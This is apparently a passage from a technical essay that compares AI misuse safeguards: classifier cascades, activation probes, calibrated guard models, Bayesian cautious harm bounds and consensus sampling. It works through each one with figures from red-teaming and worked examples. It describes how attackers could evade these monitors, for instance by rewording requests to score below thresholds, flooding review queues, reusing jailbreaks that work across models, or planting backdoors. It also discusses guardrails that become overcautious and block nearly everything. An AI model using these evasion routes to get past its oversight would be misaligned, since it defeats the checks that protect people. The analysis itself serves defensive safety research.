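| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost |
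|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last system as the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is unremarkable. Even at the first system's rate, the average would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The payment scheme and the questions also changed between tests. The table does support the claim that the cascade greatly reduced computation with no visible loss of protection.

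No tester found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions at that level of detail. The same was true of the earlier two-classifier cascade until expert testers outside the paid programme found such attacks, using substantial effort and automated tools. Surviving a fixed amount of red-teaming is evidence about how much effort an attack takes, but much weaker evidence that no attack exists.

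The move to a single classifier for the whole exchange complicates the case for judging an answer by itself. Testers had beaten the older system by eliciting answers whose meaning was clear only when read with the request, and a classifier that reads both can catch more of them.

### When the second judge is no better

Escalation improves a decision only if the second judge does better than the first on the cases it receives. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe that runs without a second stage, on a model that carries out long computing tasks. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. Sending the probe's doubtful cases to Kimi K3 could easily have made the results worse.

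The comparison favours the probe because the same labelling procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. The probe and Kimi K3 were closer on single requests from an outside benchmark, where the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. Kimi K3 also flagged almost none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while the probe flagged 0.56%. A language model might therefore be a useful second judge of short requests but a poor judge of long sessions.

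Combining two judges also works better when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with those of one external classifier let fewer attacks through than averaging the scores of the two external classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute.

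### Confident misses never reach the reviewer

A cascade passes on only the requests that its first stage finds doubtful, so nobody looks again at a harmful request with a very low score. Among harmful requests, let $q_{\text{low}}$ be the share that score below the lower threshold, $q_{\text{mid}}$ the share that go to the second judge, and $m$ the share of those that the second judge lets through. The share the system misses is

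$$q_{\text{low}}+q_{\text{mid}}\,m.$$

Suppose 10% of harmful requests score below the lower threshold and are allowed, while 20% score in the middle and go to a second judge, which misses a quarter of them. The system then misses 15% of harmful requests, and a perfect second judge would reduce this only to 10%. If attackers find a wording that moves half of all harmful requests below the lower threshold, the system misses at least 50%, however good the second judge is, because those requests never reach it.

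Lowering the threshold makes confident misses less likely. For their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first stage would flag the vast majority of attacks in their own red-teaming data. This deals with attacks similar to those, but a lower threshold uses more computation, and a new kind of attack may still score below it.

Reviewing a random sample of the requests the probe clears would reveal some of these misses, but very slowly. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful and the probe confidently clears 10 of the harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 cleared requests would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those 10.

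Even when the average success rate is low, attacks can also still succeed for many harmful behaviours. *Monitoring Activations* replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made on the unprotected model. The success rate fell from 8.27% of attempts to 0.56% when counting only successes that the probe had not flagged by the end of the response. But for 16 of 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The agent had received no feedback from the probe, so it had not adapted its attacks to evade detection.

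### How many cases reviewers receive

A developer who pays for review needs to know in advance how many cases will need it, and that number depends on calibration. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases, most written in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Training penalized the guard when its confidence in one format differed from its reliability on other versions of the same case, and it penalized overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

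The team then chose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of the development cases and pass on the rest. They applied that threshold to three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or safety policies. The table compares the guard with a version trained without the confidence penalty.

| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with the penalty | 73% | 78% | 76% |
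| Coverage without it | 34% | 42% | 41% |
| F1 on decided cases, with the penalty | 75.0% | 67.2% | 82.3% |
| F1 on decided cases, without it | 87.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% |
| F1 on all cases, with the penalty | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

The developer planned to send about 20% of cases to reviewers. With the penalty, reviewers would receive 22% to 27%, and without it 58% to 66%, roughly three times the planned number. Keeping the workload close to the plan is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show that the calibrated guard is better at identifying its own mistakes, because the two versions decided different shares of the cases. The version without the penalty may have a higher F1 simply because it decided only the easiest ones. On PolicyGuardBench, sending the least certain 22% of cases to reviewers raised the calibrated guard's F1 by only 2.4 points, so most of its errors there must have been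 fairly confident.

Pham and colleagues did not test attacks. They mention that a guard with too little confidence in its correct verdicts will overload the review queue, and an attacker could overload it on purpose. Suppose a team can review 1,000 requests a day and usually receives 800. Attackers send another 9,200 harmless but doubtful ones, so the team can review only a tenth of the total. If the system refuses every unreviewed request, it refuses about 720 of the 800 requests from ordinary users. If it answers them, a harmful request has a 90% chance of getting through without review.

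A language model can handle a flood of escalated requests if it has enough compute. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the second stage would need about 18 times as much compute if it received all traffic instead of 5.5%. Limits on escalated requests per account would reduce the problem for human reviewers too, but they would burden specialists as much as limits on blocked requests do.

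### Acting on the worst plausible estimate

When there is no better judge to escalate a request to, a developer could make the estimate of harm more cautious. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a system that keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Each hypothesis gives its own probability that an action will cause harm. They use the highest of these estimates from any hypothesis that is still plausible, rather than the usual average weighted by how probable the hypotheses are, and block the action if the highest estimate is above a limit.

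Suppose three hypotheses fit what a system knows about an unusual kind of request.

| Hypothesis | Probability of the hypothesis | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average probability of harm is 0.77%, so a system with a limit of 1% would answer. To select the plausible hypotheses, the cautious rule ranks them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha=5\%$, it keeps A and B, so the estimate is 2% and the system refuses. With $\alpha=0.5\%$, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 50%. With $\alpha=20\%$, it keeps only A, and the estimate is 0.1%, which is less cautious than the average.

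A small enough $\alpha$ gives a guarantee. Let $\pi^*$ be the probability that the system gave the true hypothesis before seeing any data, and let $I_\alpha$ be the set of plausible hypotheses. If $\alpha<\delta\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P_{\text{true}}(\text{harm}\mid x)\;\le\;\max_{i\in I_\alpha}P_i(\text{harm}\mid x)$$

for every action or request $x$, at every point in time.

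The proof relies on a property of Bayesian updating. Data produced by the true hypothesis can temporarily lower its probability, but the chance that this probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never falls that far, it stays above $\alpha$. The total in the plausibility test cannot exceed 1, so the true hypothesis then always passes. The maximum is therefore taken over a set that includes the true probability of harm, so it cannot be lower than that probability.

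Unlike a conformal guarantee, this one doesn't require new requests to resemble old ones. It covers every $x$ at once, including one that an attacker picks after studying the system. But it assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the system can calculate the probabilities exactly. For requests to a chatbot, the true hypothesis would have to describe how all the data arise, including any data that attackers supply. If that hypothesis had a starting probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below one in 100 million, and almost any far-fetched hypothesis could then block an answer.

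### How caution blocked nearly everything

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among 10 actions, each described by 10 features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features bring a reward, and the agent learns about this list from noisy results. If a reward exceeds a set level, the game "explodes" and ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its aims conflict with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games for each version of the guardrail.

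With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. Explosions and rewards were both rare, even when the limit on the probability of harm was fairly loose. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the ordinary average.

The game has 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.005%. Above roughly 0.1%, the theorem gives no guarantee. The useful settings may therefore have had no meaningful guarantee. The average with a strict limit also prevented all explosions, so it is hard to see what the cautious rule added in this game.

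A guardrail that knew the hidden list also failed when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. If every action carried a 10% risk, about 93% of 25-turn games would end in an explosion, because the risk accumulates with each turn, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts.

Applied to refusals, the rule would add caution only where the plausible hypotheses give different estimates of the chance of harmful intent. If a system has seen the household chemicals question many thousands of times, those estimates should all be near 0.3%, and the cautious estimate would hardly differ from the average. For a request in an unknown cipher, the estimates would vary, and at least one would probably be high enough for the system to refuse. As with Rejectron, this would burden harmless users whose requests are unfamiliar.

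Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, because a harmless action may count as harmful under some simple hypothesis no matter how much data there is. They also ask how to correct for errors when a neural network approximates the probabilities, and how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate, which a person writing jailbreaks would also be looking for.

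### Comparing an answer with silence

A related proposal compares the harm expected from an answer with the harm expected from giving none. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines a model that estimates the probability of statements and is never rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so "a user said she is a nurse" would count as evidence, but not proof, that she is one.

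Before releasing an answer, the system uses this model to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer, $p_1$, and if it abstains, $p_0$. It withholds the answer when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;\ge\;\alpha.$$

Each term is the logarithm of the odds of harm, and $\alpha$ is now the largest increase in these log-odds that the developer will accept. The comparison excludes harm that would have happened anyway, and $H$ in the decision rule should exclude it too.

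When probabilities are small, log-odds measure relative change. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.001% to 0.002% increases the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 10% to 15% increases them by only 0.46. With $\alpha=0.5$, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds 5,000 times as much probability of the same harm. The proposal sets a floor below which all probabilities count as equal, so changes among the very smallest risks would not trigger the rule. A developer who wanted to minimize expected harm would compare the probabilities directly.

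The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where it isn't need separate analysis. One example is when someone has just mixed two cleaning products and feels dizzy.

The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a model which systematically underestimates harm in pursuit of its own goal. The theorem bounds the probability of this, given assumptions about how rare such models are and how training selects among them. It does not cover misuse by people or adversarial queries. The withholding rule is still relevant to refusals, but its protection against an attacker depends entirely on whether the estimates of $p_1$ and $p_0$ remain reliable under attack.

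### Answering only when models agree

Consensus sampling doesn't estimate harm at all. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from the idea that an answer is more likely to be safe if several models could easily have given it. A developer has $k$ models and believes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The method works as follows:

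1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write an answer $y$.
2. Calculate how probable $y$ is under each of the $k$ models.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these figures divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If the answer is not accepted, start again. After $R$ failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and only three possible answers to a request. Two of the models are safe, and the third always gives the harmful answer.

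| | Harmless answer 1 | Harmless answer 2 | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| Model 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the two lowest | 20% | 19.5% | 1% |
| Average of all three | 33.3% | 32.7% | 34% |
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 59.7% | 2.9% |

Picking a model at random would give the harmful answer 34% of the time. Consensus sampling almost always rejects that answer because two of the three models assign it a low probability. The chance of producing and accepting an answer in a given round equals the average of the two lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. Each round therefore has a 1% chance of ending with the harmful answer and a 39.5% chance of ending with a harmless one. With $R=5$, the system gives the harmful answer 2.3% of the time and abstains 7.5% of the time.

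The guarantee follows from the same calculation. For any set of harmful answers $U$, whether or not anyone can define or recognize it,

$$P(\text{the system's answer is in } U)\;\le\;R\times(\text{average probability of } U \text{ under the } s \text{ safest models}).$$

In each round, the chance of returning a particular answer is the average of its $s$ lowest probabilities across the models, which cannot exceed its average probability under the $s$ safest models. Summing over the answers in $U$ and over $R$ rounds gives the bound, which is 5% in the example. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve the trade-off between this worst-case risk and the chance of abstaining.

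The bound applies to each request separately, so 30 attempts at 2.3% each would give about a 50% chance of at least one harmful answer.

### Enough safe models, and enough overlap

The guarantee is worthless if fewer than $s$ models are safe. If model 2 in the example also always gave the harmful answer, the two lowest probabilities for that answer would be 1% and 100%, while the two lowest for each harmless answer would both be zero. The system could then accept only the harmful answer, and with $R=5$ it would do so about 97% of the time. The developer could protect against this by setting $s=1$, but the system would then abstain on about 95% of such requests.

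Some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. When one prompt makes most of the models comply, their agreement no longer indicates safety, which is the main obstacle to using the method against jailbreaks. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training. To defeat the method, an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than $k-s$ of the models. This requires access to their training, which a jailbreak does not need.

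The safe models must also overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same answers. Adding up the lower of models 1 and 2's probabilities for each answer gives an overlap of 80%. For three models with two safe ones, the chance of abstaining is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\text{overlap}}{2}\right)^{R},$$

which is 7.8% for $R=5$, close to the actual 7.5%. With an overlap of 20%, keeping this limit below 5% would take 29 rounds. The risk could then be as much as 29 times that of the safest models. That might be acceptable for a hidden message that an honest model would produce once in a billion answers, but not for a harmful request that ordinary models answer 1% of the time.

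Overlap is likely to be poor for long answers. Two models can give answers with the same content and still assign very different probabilities to any particular wording, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing overlap by changing how models produce answers, but leave most of that to later work.

Their experiment avoided the difficulty. They generated images from 30 prompts with three sources, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the unsafe source gave zero probability to every image except its own, which made its images easy to reject. With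 only 30 prompts, the true rate at which the method returns unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The method did behave as predicted, which is what Kalai and colleagues meant the experiment to check.

Using independently developed models would make shared flaws less likely, but the method needs the exact probability that each model assigns to an answer, which companies don't always provide. Pham and colleagues could not measure the calibration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 because their interfaces did not return these probabilities.

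Short outputs would suit consensus sampling better, since models' outputs can easily overlap when only a few answers are possible. A developer could apply it to the verdicts of several guard models, so that the system answers a request only when enough of them classify it as harmless. The guards would still need to fail on different requests. Guards trained on similar data may all clear the same disguised request. Adding more of them would then help less than adding one that works differently, such as a probe on the model's activations.
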